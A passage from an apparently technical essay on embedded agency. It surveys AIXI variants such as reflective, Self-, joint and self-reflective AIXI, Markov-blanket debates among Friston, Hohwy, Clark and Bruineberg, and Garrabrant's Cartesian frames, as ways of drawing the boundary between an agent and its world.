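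## The embedded-agency arguments and the replies that keep the channel

In 2015, Nate Soares gave several reasons why an agent inside the world does not fit the loop of actions and perceptions in Hutter's theory. Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant added more in 2018 and 2019, under the name "embedded agency". People who wanted to repair AIXI, including Hutter, have answered some of these arguments with new versions of the agent, which change what it believes about other agents and itself but keep the channel for its actions and perceptions.

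### The Heating Up game

Soares imagines a box that holds ten prizes and is meant to give each agent only one. An agent takes a single prize with action P. It can also crack the box open with action X and take all ten, but finding X requires reversing a hash, a function that is easy to compute and very hard to undo. The box has a thermometer and destroys all the prizes if the agent gives off too much heat. The agent therefore gets 1 for P and 10 for X if it stays cool, and 0 for any action if it doesn't.

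Hutter's framework cannot represent this game as an environment. Its environments respond only to the actions they receive, so they must respond in the same way to two agents that send X, even if one guessed X and the other ran hot for a week computing it. Soares adds that the best achievable score depends on the agent's hardware, because some machines might be able to compute X without getting too hot.

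The heat breaks the assumption of no other influence because the agent affects the world through something other than its actions. This influence runs in the opposite direction from Everett's tampering with Alice's tape. The agent's percepts can keep their format and be perfectly reliable.

When Soares announced the paper on LessWrong, a commenter called benjyhirsch asked why the agent couldn't sense the heat. He suggested that with thermometers on its hardware and their readings in its input stream, the agent could learn from experience which actions go with which temperatures. Soares replied that Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence has no channel to carry heat from the agent to the environment. An agent that scores well on the measure might also do well at the game if someone added such a channel, but the measure doesn't test for this. AIXItl, a computable version of AIXI, would almost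 certainly fail, because it cannot consider computing less for a few steps. Soares cared less about this game than about the lack of any measure for problems in which an agent's physical body matters.

The commenter seems right about learning, since a robot can learn to expect heat after a long calculation much as it learns to expect rain after thunder. But to use that knowledge, the robot needs "think less" among its options, so Soares seems right about choosing.

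Wyeth (2025), in *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, makes roughly this point and concludes that the example is not very good. If an approximation of AIXI controls which computations run on its hardware, it will learn what they do to its surroundings. If it has no such control, the game is unfair to it, though with experience it could still predict that it will overheat. In Wyeth's harder version, the heat makes the agent's hardware fail, so it takes actions it did not intend. He credits Samuel Alexander with a simpler case, in which a robot cleans up a nuclear disaster site where radiation in some rooms flips bits and makes it misbehave. AIXI would keep going back into those rooms, planning each time to behave properly.

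The radiation poses the same problem as Bensinger's pill but is harder to dismiss as science fiction. AIXI plans its later actions instead of predicting them, so it wouldn't expect another lapse even after a hundred. Wyeth's first repair, developed with Hutter, was an agent he calls hardened AIXI. At every step, it recalculates which actions it really took, and it treats any corruption as something that happened outside it.

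### A world too big to simulate

Soares also argues from size. Solomonoff's predictor can learn any computable world because it runs every program, which makes it larger than any of the worlds it considers. A machine inside the world has to limit which programs it runs. Suppose it considers only programs shorter than $l$ bits that run for at most $t$ steps between one observation and the next. To make a single prediction it has to run all of them, which takes more than $t$ steps. The world that contains the machine must carry out those steps too, so the machine does not consider that world. For instance, with a thousand programs and a limit of a million steps each, the machine may need a billion steps per turn, but it has excluded every world that takes more than a million. It therefore gives zero probability to its own existence. Raising the limit does not help, because the machine's running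 time rises with it.

This argument challenges realizability, the condition that the true process is among the hypotheses, rather than any of the three assumptions. A predictor could have a fixed format, certain data and perfect shielding, and still be too small to simulate its world. The argument would apply equally to an agent with no fixed boundary. *The World Is Bigger!* (2025) shows that realizability and the boundary are separable issues. Its environment is a universal computer that simulates the agent, yet the paper still describes what the agent can do by its input and output behaviour, as a finite string.

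How much an agent loses without realizability depends on what one wants from it. *Embedded Agency* treats each hypothesis as an expert and its probability as the agent's trust in that expert. If the agent starts with trust $\pi(h)$ in expert $h$, then on the logarithmic score it can never fall behind that expert by more than

$$\log\frac{1}{\pi(h)}$$

in total, whether or not any of the experts is right. An expert that starts with a trust of 1/1,024 can beat the agent by ten bits at most, over all of time. AIXI's predictions are therefore nearly as good as those of any computable predictor even if the world itself is not computable. But the agent's probabilities may swing back and forth forever and be badly calibrated, and it may be wrong about hidden causes. The known results on how well AIXI acts, as opposed to how well it predicts, all require realizability.

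Demski and Garrabrant object that AIXI can define rationality only by making the agent much bigger than its world, and they think embedded agents face problems that differ in kind from the one AIXI solves. They don't object to idealizations as such, so their objection applies even if AIXI is an idealization that nobody ever meant to run.

Wyeth agrees that AIXI is the wrong tool for studying limited computing, since an agent with unlimited computing has no use for a calculator or scratch paper. He also thinks the critics have set a very high bar, because a full theory of agents that run efficiently on real machines would practically be a design for superintelligence. He therefore asks how an embedded agent with unlimited computing should act, though he admits that the question may not be well defined, since no such agent could exist in a computationally bounded universe. Studying embeddedness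 separately from limited computing still seems sensible, because radiation would corrupt a robot's actions however fast its processor was.

### An input nobody designed

Soares also mentions that the boundary between agent and environment can shift over time, which is a problem for the fixed format. For example, a robot might fit itself with another camera or move part of its memory to a rented server. In the same LessWrong exchange, benjyhirsch replied that even if an agent took over every camera and microphone it could reach through the internet, their signals would join its existing stream of observations, and it could learn to predict the abrupt changes in the stream. Hutter had made a similar point about large symbol sets. The reply works well for cameras reached through the internet, because their signals arrive through a network connection that was already one of the agent's inputs.

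In a stranger experiment, described in 2002, Jon Bird and Paul Layzell designed an oscillator (a circuit that produces a regular signal) using a genetic search, which varies candidate designs and keeps the ones that score best. According to Soares, the search used the circuit tracks on its motherboard as a radio to amplify oscillating signals from nearby computers. Soares cites the result as a warning that a powerful optimizer may find strategies its designers assumed were impossible. The signals were also an input that no designer had chosen, and an engineer listing the circuit's inputs before the experiment would have had no reason to include the nearby computers.

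A defender of the channel could reply that the boundary around the search never moved. The search needed only a score for each circuit, both before and after the radio appeared. The circuit had gained a sense, but the search was doing the learning. This reply is correct for the experiment, but it depends on drawing the boundary around the search. A learner built out of such circuits might pick up radio signals in the parts that do its computing. Switching on a nearby computer would then change its calculations without any signal reaching it as a symbol from its list of possible inputs.

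### Alexei and Emmy

*Embedded Agency* contrasts two characters, Alexei and Emmy. Alexei, who stands for agents like AIXI, is playing a video game. He can hold the whole game in his head, along with every other game it might be, and he never needs to think about himself. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change and is smaller than it. She has no well-defined input and output channels. She can reason about and improve herself, and she is made of the same sort of parts as everything around her. Demski and Garrabrant warn that these features are closely connected.

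Emmy is made of the same parts as the world, so anything that can happen to matter can happen to her. This counts against the assumption of no other influence. The anvil and the pill are examples of threats from outside. Demski and Garrabrant add threats from within, such as a part of herself that Emmy sets up to pursue a subgoal and that may then work against her.

It also means that Emmy's choice is one more fact about the world, which she might come to know before she acts. In their example, an agent can take either a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill and cares only about money. Suppose it reasons well about itself and knows that it will not take the ten. The probability of taking the ten, $P(A)$, is then 0, and the probability of any result $B$ given that it takes the ten is

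$$P(B\mid A)=\frac{P(B\,\&\,A)}{P(A)}=\frac{0}{0}$$

Agents that work by proof can do worse. Suppose an agent looks for a proof of a statement of the form "if I take the five I get $x$, and if I take the ten I get $y$", and takes the five if it finds a proof in which $x$ is larger. If it could prove "if I take the five I get 5, and if I take the ten I get 0", it would take the five. The statement would then be true, because the agent would get 5 and would not take the ten, and in logic a false condition implies anything. By Löb's theorem, if one can prove that a proof of a statement would make it true, one can prove the statement itself. So given enough time, the agent finds the proof and takes the five.

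Alexei avoids this trouble because he treats his actions as inputs to the game and never asks what the game implies about them, which is a real advantage of the boundary. Demski and Garrabrant observe that a decision problem looks easy from the outside because whoever states it has already divided the world into an agent and everything else, with a hole where the agent goes, "which is most of the work".

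Copies make it harder to draw a boundary around an agent. A world much larger than Emmy may contain duplicates of her, which raises the question of what counts as her output, as well as how to weigh the duplicates as evidence. If two robots run the same program on the same memories, the same reasoning moves both pairs of arms. Whether Emmy controls both robots or only one depends on where she draws the boundary around herself. Like the heat in Soares's game, the copies make the world depend on how Emmy thinks, even where her own arms don't reach.

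Some of the remedies depend on the fixed format more than Alexei does. Suppose a player draws a high or a low card at random and may show it to an opponent, who then states a probability $p$ that it is high. The player loses $p^2$ dollars. Showing a low card costs nothing, but if the player always shows low cards, the opponent can infer that a hidden card is high, which costs the player a dollar. The average loss is then 50 cents. A player who never shows the card leaves $p$ at 1/2 and loses 25 cents every time. Updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, recommends whatever policy would have seemed best before the deal, so a player who follows it keeps the card hidden. But Demski and Garrabrant point out that this makes sense only if the earlier self could foresee every possible situation, and an embedded agent has to be able to think of new ones.

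### Putting other agents among the hypotheses

AIXI's hypotheses never contain another agent like itself, and simply adding such agents to the list doesn't fix this. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, describe two players who are each unsure of the other's policy. If the first player's best policy is missing from the second player's hypotheses, one can add it. But this changes the second player's beliefs and its best policy, which may now be missing from the first player's hypotheses. The players need a set of hypotheses that already contains the best responses to itself. Game theorists call the problem of finding such a set the grain-of-truth problem.

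In 2015 Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano introduced the reflective oracle, which makes such a set possible. In the theory of computation, an oracle is an imaginary box that answers questions no program can answer. A reflective oracle answers questions of the form "does this program output a 1 with probability greater than $p$?", where the program may itself consult the oracle.

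The oracle can answer consistently even if a program asks whether it will itself output a 1 with probability greater than 1/2 and then does the opposite. Let $q$ be the probability that the oracle answers yes. The program outputs a 1 only after a no, so it does so with probability $1-q$. If $1-q$ were more than 1/2, the oracle would always have to answer yes, which would make $1-q$ equal to 0. If it were less than 1/2, the oracle would always have to answer no, which would make $1-q$ equal to 1. The only consistent value is $q=1/2$. The program then outputs a 1 with probability exactly 1/2, and the rules allow the oracle to answer at random when the probability exactly equals $p$.

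Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor used the device the same year to define reflective AIXI. Its hypotheses are programs that can consult the oracle, and its own policy is also such a program, so it can consider worlds that contain equally capable agents. In *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016), Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein showed that one reflective oracle is limit-computable. This means a program can keep revising its guess at each of the oracle's answers and eventually settle on the right one, though it cannot tell when it has settled. Wyeth and Hutter consider reflective AIXI underappreciated, partly because nobody has proved as good a computability result for AIXI itself.

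This reply answers well the objection that the agent is a stranger kind of thing than its world. It doesn't answer the size argument, because reflective AIXI has unlimited computing power, which Wyeth and Hutter call its main and serious limitation. It also keeps the input channel, through which the agent reads symbols from a finite alphabet. The earlier proofs used an alphabet of only two symbols. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) extends the results to larger alphabets, but the designer still has to choose the alphabet in advance.

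### Predicting one's own actions

*Self-Predictive Universal AI* (Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, 2023) introduced Self-AIXI, an agent that is unsure of its own policy as well as of its environment. It keeps one set of probabilities over environments, which it updates on its percepts, and another over policies, which it updates on its own past actions. For each available action, it estimates the reward that would follow if it afterwards behaved as it predicts it will, and it takes the action with the highest estimate.

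Self-AIXI therefore doesn't assume that it will always make the best choice later. If its record shows that it misbehaved in nine of the last ten irradiated rooms, it can stay out of the next one because it expects to misbehave there, which AIXI could not do.

The drawback is that Self-AIXI may not trust itself when it should. Wyeth gives the example of an agent that swims very well and wants to reach another island. Once in the water, it could choose either to swim or to sink. Suppose reaching the island is worth 1, staying 0.5 and drowning 0. AIXI assumes that it will swim, so it values the jump at 1 and goes. If Self-AIXI gives itself only a 40% chance of swimming, it values the jump at 0.4 and stays on shore, so it never finds out that it would have swum. Wyeth sees this trade-off as inherent. An agent built to trust its own plans could not reason about rooms where those plans fail.

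Catt and colleagues offered a proof that Self-AIXI eventually performs as well as possible. Wyeth objects that they assume the optimal policy is among the agent's hypotheses without giving a case in which it is, and that a second, technical condition more or less assumes the conclusion. Reflective oracles fix the first problem. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) agrees that the original assumptions lack justification, and avoids them by having the agent act randomly a small fraction of the time. With this change, the agent performs within a small margin of the best possible.

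*Embedded Agency* had already described a limit of random exploration. Exploration shows an agent what happens when it acts unpredictably, which can differ from what happens when it acts on purpose if others can predict it well. For example, an agent might apply for a job as a security guard with an interviewer who can read its source code. A theft that comes from a rare random choice may go unpunished, because the interviewer could not have predicted it. An applicant that learned from such thefts might conclude that stealing pays and adopt it as a policy, which the interviewer would see at once.

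Self-AIXI also keeps its beliefs about itself separate from its beliefs about the world. It could play a hundred games against an exact duplicate and learn nothing from its own moves about the duplicate's next move. Meulemans and colleagues therefore classify it as a decoupled agent.

### Joint AIXI

The most direct way to put the agent's actions inside its hypotheses is to apply Solomonoff's prior to the whole record of actions and percepts. Wyeth and Hutter call the resulting agent joint AIXI. Researchers had usually assumed it would fail, but apparently nobody had analysed it in detail.

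In the joint model, the agent's actions count as evidence. Suppose two hypotheses are equally probable and predict the same percepts, but one gave the agent's latest action a probability of 0.9 and the other gave it 0.3. The first is now three times as probable as the second. AIXI's hypotheses don't predict actions, so under AIXI the two would remain equally probable.

Wyeth and Hutter tested joint AIXI on one of the simplest possible environments, which answers every action with a copy of it. This is Everett when he follows the rule "copy". Let $a_{1:t}$ be the agent's first $t$ actions and $\xi^U(a_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t})$ the probability that joint AIXI gives to receiving exactly those symbols back. There is an infinite sequence of actions for which

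$$\xi^U(a_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t})\to 0\quad\text{as } t\to\infty$$

For AIXI, the corresponding probability never falls below a fixed positive number, because the program "copy" has positive prior weight and predicts every percept correctly. Joint AIXI keeps failing to predict a pattern that a person would quickly notice.

When Solomonoff's probabilities for the next symbol add up to less than 1, one can normalize them by dividing each by their total. In a second result, Wyeth and Hutter show that after this change, joint AIXI does learn the copying environment, along with every other deterministic environment that keeps responding, whatever actions the agent takes. Together, the two results imply that the original agent's error is to keep giving substantial probability to there being no next symbol, rather than to expect the wrong one. When it errs, it might assign 0.60 to the copy, 0.01 to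 the other symbol and 0.39 to silence, and normalizing would turn the 0.60 into about 0.98. Martin, Everitt and Hutter had interpreted the missing probability as the agent's estimate of its own death. On that reading, joint AIXI understands Everett but keeps giving substantial probability to its own imminent death.

The negative result depends on an adversarial sequence of actions. Joint AIXI's actions are too hard to compute to be among its own hypotheses, so Wyeth and Hutter could prove nothing useful about them and allowed for the worst case. Such a sequence cannot be computable, and the agent's own policy might never produce one. Wyeth and Hutter say they do not know whether joint AIXI would behave well in reasonable environments. The positive result covers only deterministic environments and seems unlikely to extend to random ones.

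Joint AIXI can therefore be used as evidence for either side. Wyeth and Hutter conclude that the difficulty of proving anything about it justifies Hutter's original decision to treat actions as inputs. But they also describe a mixture in which each hypothesis predicts both actions and percepts, while its weight depends only on how well it predicts percepts. Up to a constant factor, this mixture gives every sequence of percepts at least as much probability as AIXI does. So the learning problem seems to come from treating actions as evidence about the environment, which an agent can avoid while still having hypotheses about its own behaviour.

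### Joint models with a grain of truth

Wyeth removes the adversary by giving the joint model a reflective oracle. The agent's actions then come from a process that is among its own hypotheses, so the usual convergence theorems apply. He calls this agent self-reflective AIXI. Like Self-AIXI, it plans one step ahead and predicts the rest of its behaviour. If radiation sometimes swaps its chosen action for another at random, it takes the best action given that risk, without the special machinery in hardened AIXI. It also avoids dividing by zero in the five-and-ten problem, because it gives every finite history a nonzero probability. Wyeth thinks the case where an action's probability gets very close to zero is still worth investigating.

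With a reflective oracle, the choice between joint and separate beliefs matters little. A model of the agent and a model of the environment can be combined into one program, and a joint program can supply both models, so the two kinds of belief assign the same probabilities up to a constant factor. Wyeth concludes that Self-AIXI can approximately learn that it is an embedded agent, and that self-reflective AIXI can learn that it is not. This seems the most important result among the replies because it makes the separation of self from world, at least for actions, an initial bias that evidence can correct. A further theorem was meant to show that an agent that trusts itself enough will act almost optimally, but Wyeth has since marked the proof as broken and doubts that the theorem is true as stated.

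Meulemans and colleagues, a group mostly at Google that includes Hutter, independently reached a similar design in November 2025. Their agents have beliefs about "universes", each describing the agent's policy and its environment together. The group was mainly interested in worlds with several agents, where this joint model makes a practical difference.

Take a prisoner's dilemma in which two players get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the player it betrays gets 0. Let $s$ be the agent's probability that the other player will make the same choice as it does. Cooperating is then worth $3s$ and defecting is worth $s+5(1-s)$, so cooperating is better when

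$$s>\tfrac57$$

An agent that is more than about 71% sure that the other player's choice will match its own will cooperate. Classical game theory recommends defection even against an exact copy, because it evaluates each choice as an intervention that leaves the other player's choice unchanged. Evidential and causal decision theorists have long disagreed about whether an agent should count its own choice as evidence about what its copy will do, and Meulemans and colleagues side with the evidential view.

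They argue that a simplicity prior supports them. If a policy takes 1,000 bits to describe, a universe where two players run different policies needs about 2,000 bits for them, while one where both run the same policy needs 1,000 plus a short instruction to use it twice. A Solomonoff-style prior therefore favours universes with similar agents. To make the mutual predictions consistent, they prove the existence of a Reflective Universal Inductor, an alternative to the reflective oracle that can reason about universes whose inhabitants use the same predictor. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) credits the framework with addressing AIXI's inability to regard itself as embedded and its inability to consider other agents like itself.

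Some of the researchers involved still consider the matter unsettled. *Announcing AIXI Labs*, a July 2026 notice of a new safety laboratory that Wyeth is helping to set up, lists among its open questions how best to model embedded agents that reason about themselves as they improve.

### What stays fixed

The agents differ in how they treat their own actions and in whether they can consider a world that contains agents like themselves:

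| Agent | How it treats its own actions | Can it consider a world with its equals? |
|---|---|---|
| AIXI | As inputs it chooses | No |
| Reflective AIXI | As inputs it chooses | Yes |
| Self-AIXI | Predicts them separately from percepts | Only with suitable hypotheses |
| Joint AIXI | Predicts them together with percepts | No |
| Self-reflective AIXI | Predicts them together with percepts | Yes |
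| Embedded agents of Meulemans and colleagues | Predict them together with percepts | Yes |

All six agents in the table have a fixed set of possible percepts, even the last four, which give up the special status of the agent's own policy. Meulemans and colleagues write that joint prediction "lifts the barrier between external environment and self", and this is fair for actions. But like Hutter, they begin with a finite set of possible observations and a finite set of possible rewards, and the agent receives one of each per turn.

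None of Alice's four hypotheses could represent Everett's tampering. With a joint model, she could hypothesize that after a certain turn she will start writing 0s for no good reason, and she could take steps to avoid it. Her model would then include the tampering, but only through its effect on what she writes. A learner made of Bird and Layzell's circuits would benefit in the same way, since it could notice a pattern in its own odd behaviour.

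The joint model would not help Alice if Everett altered her record of the exchange. All six agents in the table treat the history of actions and percepts as certain, and Wyeth's model of corruption changes only the agent's actions. An agent that conditions on memory events can doubt its history, as the robot with the lamp did, and nothing obvious prevents someone from combining this idea with the joint model.

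Research on embedded observers has also approached percepts through physics. *The View from Within* (2026) treats an observer's records as physical variables and examines what could distinguish them from other variables. One suggestion is that a variable can serve as a record if its values are stable and reliable, which one could test by checking whether they can be copied. Quantum Darwinism, an account of how definite facts emerge from quantum physics, includes a similar idea. If the test works, the physics of a world would determine which of its parts can hold an observation, and no designer would have to specify them. The analysis covers a single observer that learns about an external system, and leaves a fuller account of agency to later work.

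## Deriving the boundary from a description of the whole world

In 2013 the neuroscientist Karl Friston proposed that one can find the boundary of a living thing in the statistics of the world that contains it. In 2020 Scott Garrabrant, who co-wrote *Embedded Agency*, took a set of possible worlds and studied the different ways of dividing them between an agent and an environment. Both start with the whole and draw the boundary afterwards, whereas Hutter's theory assumes a boundary from the start. If this worked completely, designers would not have to specify an agent's inputs in advance.

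### Markov blankets

Friston's proposal uses an idea that Judea Pearl introduced in 1988 and named after the mathematician Andrey Markov. It depends on conditional independence. Two variables $X$ and $Y$ are conditionally independent given $Z$ if, once you know $Z$, learning $Y$ tells you nothing more about $X$:

$$P(X\mid Y,Z)=P(X\mid Z)$$

A Markov blanket of a variable is a set of other variables that makes it independent of everything else in the model. It contains the variable's direct causes, its direct effects and the other direct causes of those effects.

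*The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* (Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues, 2022) uses the example of a burglar alarm that detects movement. A burglar or a neighbour's cat might cause the movement, and a power surge can also set off the alarm. A neighbour, Gloria, phones the owner if she hears the alarm. The movement's Markov blanket consists of the burglar, the cat, the alarm and the surge. The surge is included because, if the alarm has gone off, a surge would explain it and make movement less likely. Someone who knows all four learns nothing more about the movement from Gloria's call.

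To see what this implies for an agent's boundary, take a simpler model in which each variable directly affects only the next:

lamp → eye → nerve → cortex → memory

The lamp is green or red, and each link passes on the colour correctly 90% of the time, with independent errors.

| What you know | Probability that the memory records "green" |
|---|---|
| The lamp is green | 70% |
| The eye registered green | 76% |
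| The nerve signalled green | 82% |
| The cortex registered green | 90% |

In the last three rows, finding out the lamp's colour wouldn't change the probabilities for the memory. If the nerve signalled green, the memory has an 82% chance of recording "green" even if the lamp is red. The eye, the nerve and the cortex each separate the lamp from the memory, so conditional independence alone doesn't determine which of them is the agent's boundary.

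Choosing the smallest blanket, which Pearl called the Markov boundary, does not determine where the agent ends, because someone must first decide which variables are inside it. The smallest blanket of the memory is the cortex. For the cortex and memory together it is the nerve, and for the nerve, cortex and memory it is the eye.

The condition is still informative, because it can fail. Suppose a green lamp runs hot, and its heat has a 20% chance of changing a stored "green" to "red". When the cortex has registered green, the memory now records "green" with probability 90% if the lamp is red but only 72% if the lamp is green. No middle link then separates the lamp from the memory. We can therefore use the blanket to test the assumption that the world influences the agent only through the boundary. Several boundaries may pass the test, as they did before the lamp ran hot.

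### Hohwy's evidential boundary

Friston used blankets in a theory called the free energy principle. According to the theory, an organism survives by avoiding sensory states that are improbable for its kind. It can do this by improving its model of the world or by acting. Its blanket consists of sensory states, through which the world affects it, and active states, through which it affects the world. Friston suggested that the surface of a cell could be a blanket. A candle flame can't have one, because the flow of gas destroys any pattern at its surface almost at once.

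In *The self-evidencing brain* (2016), the philosopher Jakob Hohwy argues that this theory seals the mind off from the world. Suppose you see a footprint in the snow and infer that a burglar has been there. The burglar explains the footprint, and the footprint is your evidence for the burglar. If someone suggests that a hoaxer made the print, you need independent evidence to answer them, because your belief in the burglar depends on the print.

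Hohwy applies this reasoning to everything the brain receives from the senses. The brain has no independent evidence to check these signals against, because anything else it learned would also have to come through the senses. It therefore can't rule out that a scientist is feeding it false signals. On this account, a boundary separates the brain's evidence and hypotheses from the causes it has to infer.

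Hohwy's *How to Entrain Your Evil Demon* (2017) adds that such a deceiver would have to respond to its victim. When the victim tries to raise an arm, the deceiver must supply the sensations of a rising arm, so the victim partly controls the deceiver. AIXI is in a position similar to the victim's, since it can't distinguish two environment programs that always give the same perceptions in response to the same actions.

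Hohwy places the boundary at the sense organs and, on the output side, mainly at the spinal cord, with the rest of the body outside it. The footprint argument shows that a reasoner cannot use its conclusions to defend the evidence they depend on. That is true wherever the reasoning happens, so the argument doesn't establish Hohwy's location for the boundary. If the cortex does the inferring, for example, the optic nerve's signal is the evidence and the eye is another hidden cause. Regina Fabry's *Transcending the evidentiary boundary* also challenges the argument, treating it as an argument from analogy.

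### Clark's moving boundary

In *How to Knit Your Own Markov Blanket* (2017), the philosopher Andy Clark accepts that agents have Markov blankets but says that these pick out "neither a unique nor a stationary boundary". A cell has a blanket, and so does the body that contains it. In Clark's view, which one matters depends on what we want to explain.

Clark describes an experiment in which people read emotional sentences more slowly after Botox had stiffened their faces, which suggests that facial movements help people to process emotional language. One could ask whether the face is part of the thinking or only supplies input to it. Clark points out that asking whether the face is inside the mind's Markov blanket restates this question.

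Much of the dispute is about notebooks. In 1998 Clark and David Chalmers argued that a notebook could be part of the memory of a man named Otto, who relies on it because his own memory is failing. Hohwy proposes instead that Otto's brain treats the notebook as an unusually trustworthy object in the outside world. He doubts that a notebook exchanges the right kind of signals with the brain to count as part of a system that predicts its sensory input. Clark replies that a part need not work like the whole. For example, some birds swallow stones that help grind their food even though the stones are inert.

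Hohwy also says that the ordinary organism, without its tools, is probably the system that predicts its input best in the long run. Clark answers with the example of a caterpillar, which becomes a butterfly with a different body, different food and different ways of moving. No single blanket lasts its whole life, and it survives by changing form. He concludes that we should identify an agent with a process that keeps rebuilding its boundary. He gives the same answer to Hohwy's complaint that counting the notebook as part of the mind would create two overlapping agents. A blind person's cane extends the reach of the senses while it is in use and becomes one more object to find when it is lost, but the person is the same agent throughout.

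Clark and Hohwy disagree less than this suggests. Clark accepts that at any moment, given what we want to explain, there is a blanket with hidden causes beyond it. He also agrees that a person can't rule out a deceiver. The lamp example supports Clark's view that the boundary isn't unique, since three different boundaries fitted the same statistics.

But "what we want to explain" is a scientist's criterion, and a robot that picks up a cane has to decide for itself whether its evidence is now the position of the cane's tip or the pressure on its hand. Clark expects learning to make such changes, but his argument doesn't include a rule for updating beliefs during them.

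### Is the blanket in the model or in the world?

Bruineberg and colleagues object that this literature confuses two kinds of blanket. A Pearl blanket is part of a model and shows which variables the model's user can ignore. A Friston blanket is a physical boundary between an organism and its surroundings. The burglar alarm example illustrates the difference, because the blanket of the movement variable consists of a burglar, a cat, an alarm and a power surge, which are clearly not the edge of a physical object.

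A Pearl blanket also depends on which variables the modeller includes. If a model of the lamp leaves out the eye and the cortex, only the nerve comes between the lamp and the memory. The nerve then looks like the only possible boundary because the model omits the alternatives.

Bruineberg and colleagues therefore distinguish inference *with* a model from inference *within* a model. A neuroscientist who uses a network of variables to predict a brain's activity is inferring with a model. Someone who says that the brain itself infers what lies beyond its blanket is making a claim about inference within the model. Only the second kind of claim could establish where a mind ends. Bruineberg and colleagues argue that it needs further philosophical premises, which the success of the mathematics can't provide.

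The journal published the article with commentaries. Seth, Korbak and Tschantz (2022), in *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle*, find the distinction helpful but too sharp, because interpretations of blankets range along a continuum from useful tools to real features of the world. *The emperor has no blanket!* (2022) argues that the criticism should go further, since Friston blankets may not achieve what their supporters want even if one accepts them.

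The idea of a continuum seems right for cells. Placing the blanket at the membrane is more than a modeling convenience, because the membrane physically keeps molecules apart. But we know this from studying membranes, which supports Bruineberg and colleagues' point that the mathematics alone is not enough.

In *The Physics of 'As If'*, Friston makes the more cautious claim that the brain looks "as if" it were making sense of its inputs using a model of their causes, and that this mathematical equivalence allows several interpretations. This is easier to defend but less useful to an agent that has to decide what its evidence is, because an observer can describe a robot as if it were inferring the lamp's colour from the nerve or from the cortex.

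### Cartesian frames

Garrabrant's approach doesn't use statistics. Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild (2021), in *Cartesian Frames*, define a Cartesian frame over a set of possible worlds $W$ as

$$C=(A,E,\cdot),\qquad \cdot:A\times E\to W$$

Here $A$ is the set of the agent's options and $E$ is the set of possible environments. The function $\cdot$ gives the world $a\cdot e$ that results when the agent takes option $a$ in environment $e$. One can write a small frame as a table with a row for each option, a column for each environment and a world in each cell. Mathematicians already knew these structures as Chu spaces.

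An option can be any way the agent might choose to be, including how it does its thinking, and not just a signal it sends. This lets a frame represent Soares's Heating Up game, which Hutter's framework could not. Guessing the action X can be one row, which leads to ten prizes, and overheating while computing X can be another, which leads to none. Garrabrant and colleagues treat two options as equivalent only if they lead to the same world in every environment.

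The environment can also affect the agent without sending it anything. If someone has given a robot a pill that makes it turn left, a frame can represent this as a column in which every option leads to a left turn. But the frame assumes that the agent chooses freely, so it can show that a choice had no effect, but not what led the agent to choose one row over another.

### The umbrella

Consider a robot that can carry an umbrella or leave it behind, with two possible environments, rain and dry weather. If the robot can match its behaviour to the weather, it has four options:

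| Option | Rain | Dry |
|---|---|---|
| Carry | Umbrella, rain | Umbrella, dry |
| Do not carry | No umbrella, rain | No umbrella, dry |
| Carry if and only if it rains | Umbrella, rain | No umbrella, dry |
| Carry if and only if it is dry | No umbrella, rain | Umbrella, dry |

Garrabrant defines observation in terms of such conditional options. Let $S$ be the set of worlds in which some fact holds. The fact is observable if, for every pair of options $a_0$ and $a_1$, the agent has an option $a$ such that in every environment $e$

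$$a\cdot e=\begin{cases}a_0\cdot e & \text{if } a\cdot e\in S\\ a_1\cdot e & \text{if } a\cdot e\notin S\end{cases}$$

In other words, the agent must be able to do "$a_0$ if the fact holds, otherwise $a_1$" for any two things it can do.

Let $S$ be the rainy worlds, $a_0$ "carry" and $a_1$ "do not carry". The robot needs an option that gives it an umbrella in the rain and none in dry weather, which is the third row. If we swap $a_0$ and $a_1$, it needs the fourth row. The four rows contain every combination of a rainy outcome and a dry one, so every other pair of options also has a match, and rain is therefore observable.

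If we remove the two conditional rows, no remaining option has the agent carry the umbrella in rain and leave it behind in dry weather, so rain is no longer observable. Removing only one of them would have the same effect, because some pair of options would lack a match.

The definition doesn't mention a sensory channel. The robot might see the rain, hear it on the roof or feel the damp, and only the resulting options matter. An observation is therefore not a symbol that arrives in a fixed format. Oddly, if the robot has only one option, every fact is observable, because "do this if it rains, otherwise do this" is the same as that one option.

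Sensor errors are harder to accommodate. Suppose the robot relies on a moisture light that sometimes comes on in dry weather and sometimes stays off in rain. There are now four environments, since the light can be on or off in either weather. If the robot can match its behaviour only to the light, the light is observable but the rain is not, because any option in which the robot carries the umbrella when it is raining and the light is on also has it carry the umbrella when it is dry and the light is on. A fact is observable only if the robot can respond to it without error, so the definition keeps a counterpart to the assumption that data are certain.

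Whether rain is observable also depends on how detailed the description of the world is. Garrabrant and colleagues use functions that turn detailed worlds into coarser ones by ignoring details such as the colour of someone's socks. The umbrella table ignores whether the robot looked out of the window. Suppose we add that to the description of each world, and the robot looks only when it takes one of the conditional options. "Carry" and "do not carry" then lead to worlds in which it didn't look. To combine them, the robot would have to match the umbrella to the weather without looking, which it can't do. Rain is therefore observable in the coarse description but not in the detailed one. So the original frame lacked the channel partly because it left out the window.

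### One world, many frames

The same worlds can belong to many frames, and the mathematics gives no reason to prefer one over another. In the umbrella example, we could swap the table's rows and columns, making the weather the agent and the robot its environment. We could also treat the robot and the weather as a single agent that chooses among all four outcomes, or describe a bystander who has one option and faces four possible environments.

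Garrabrant and colleagues regard this flexibility as an advantage. A company, its sales department and the people who work there can each be an agent, at different levels of description. A person who has made a commitment has fewer options and can count as a subagent of the person they were before.

Frames also allow exact comparisons. In one of their examples, a driver can take a seaside road or a highway, and then discovers a country road as well. A morphism from the old frame to the new one is a pair of functions $(g,h)$ that satisfies

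$$a\cdot h(f)=g(a)\star f$$

for every old option $a$ and every new environment $f$, where $\star$ gives the outcomes in the new frame. The function $g$ matches each old road to the same road in the new frame, and $h$ matches each kind of weather in the new frame to the same weather in the old one. The equation holds because each old road still leads to the same outcome in the same weather. With a fixed boundary there would be only one frame, and nothing to compare.

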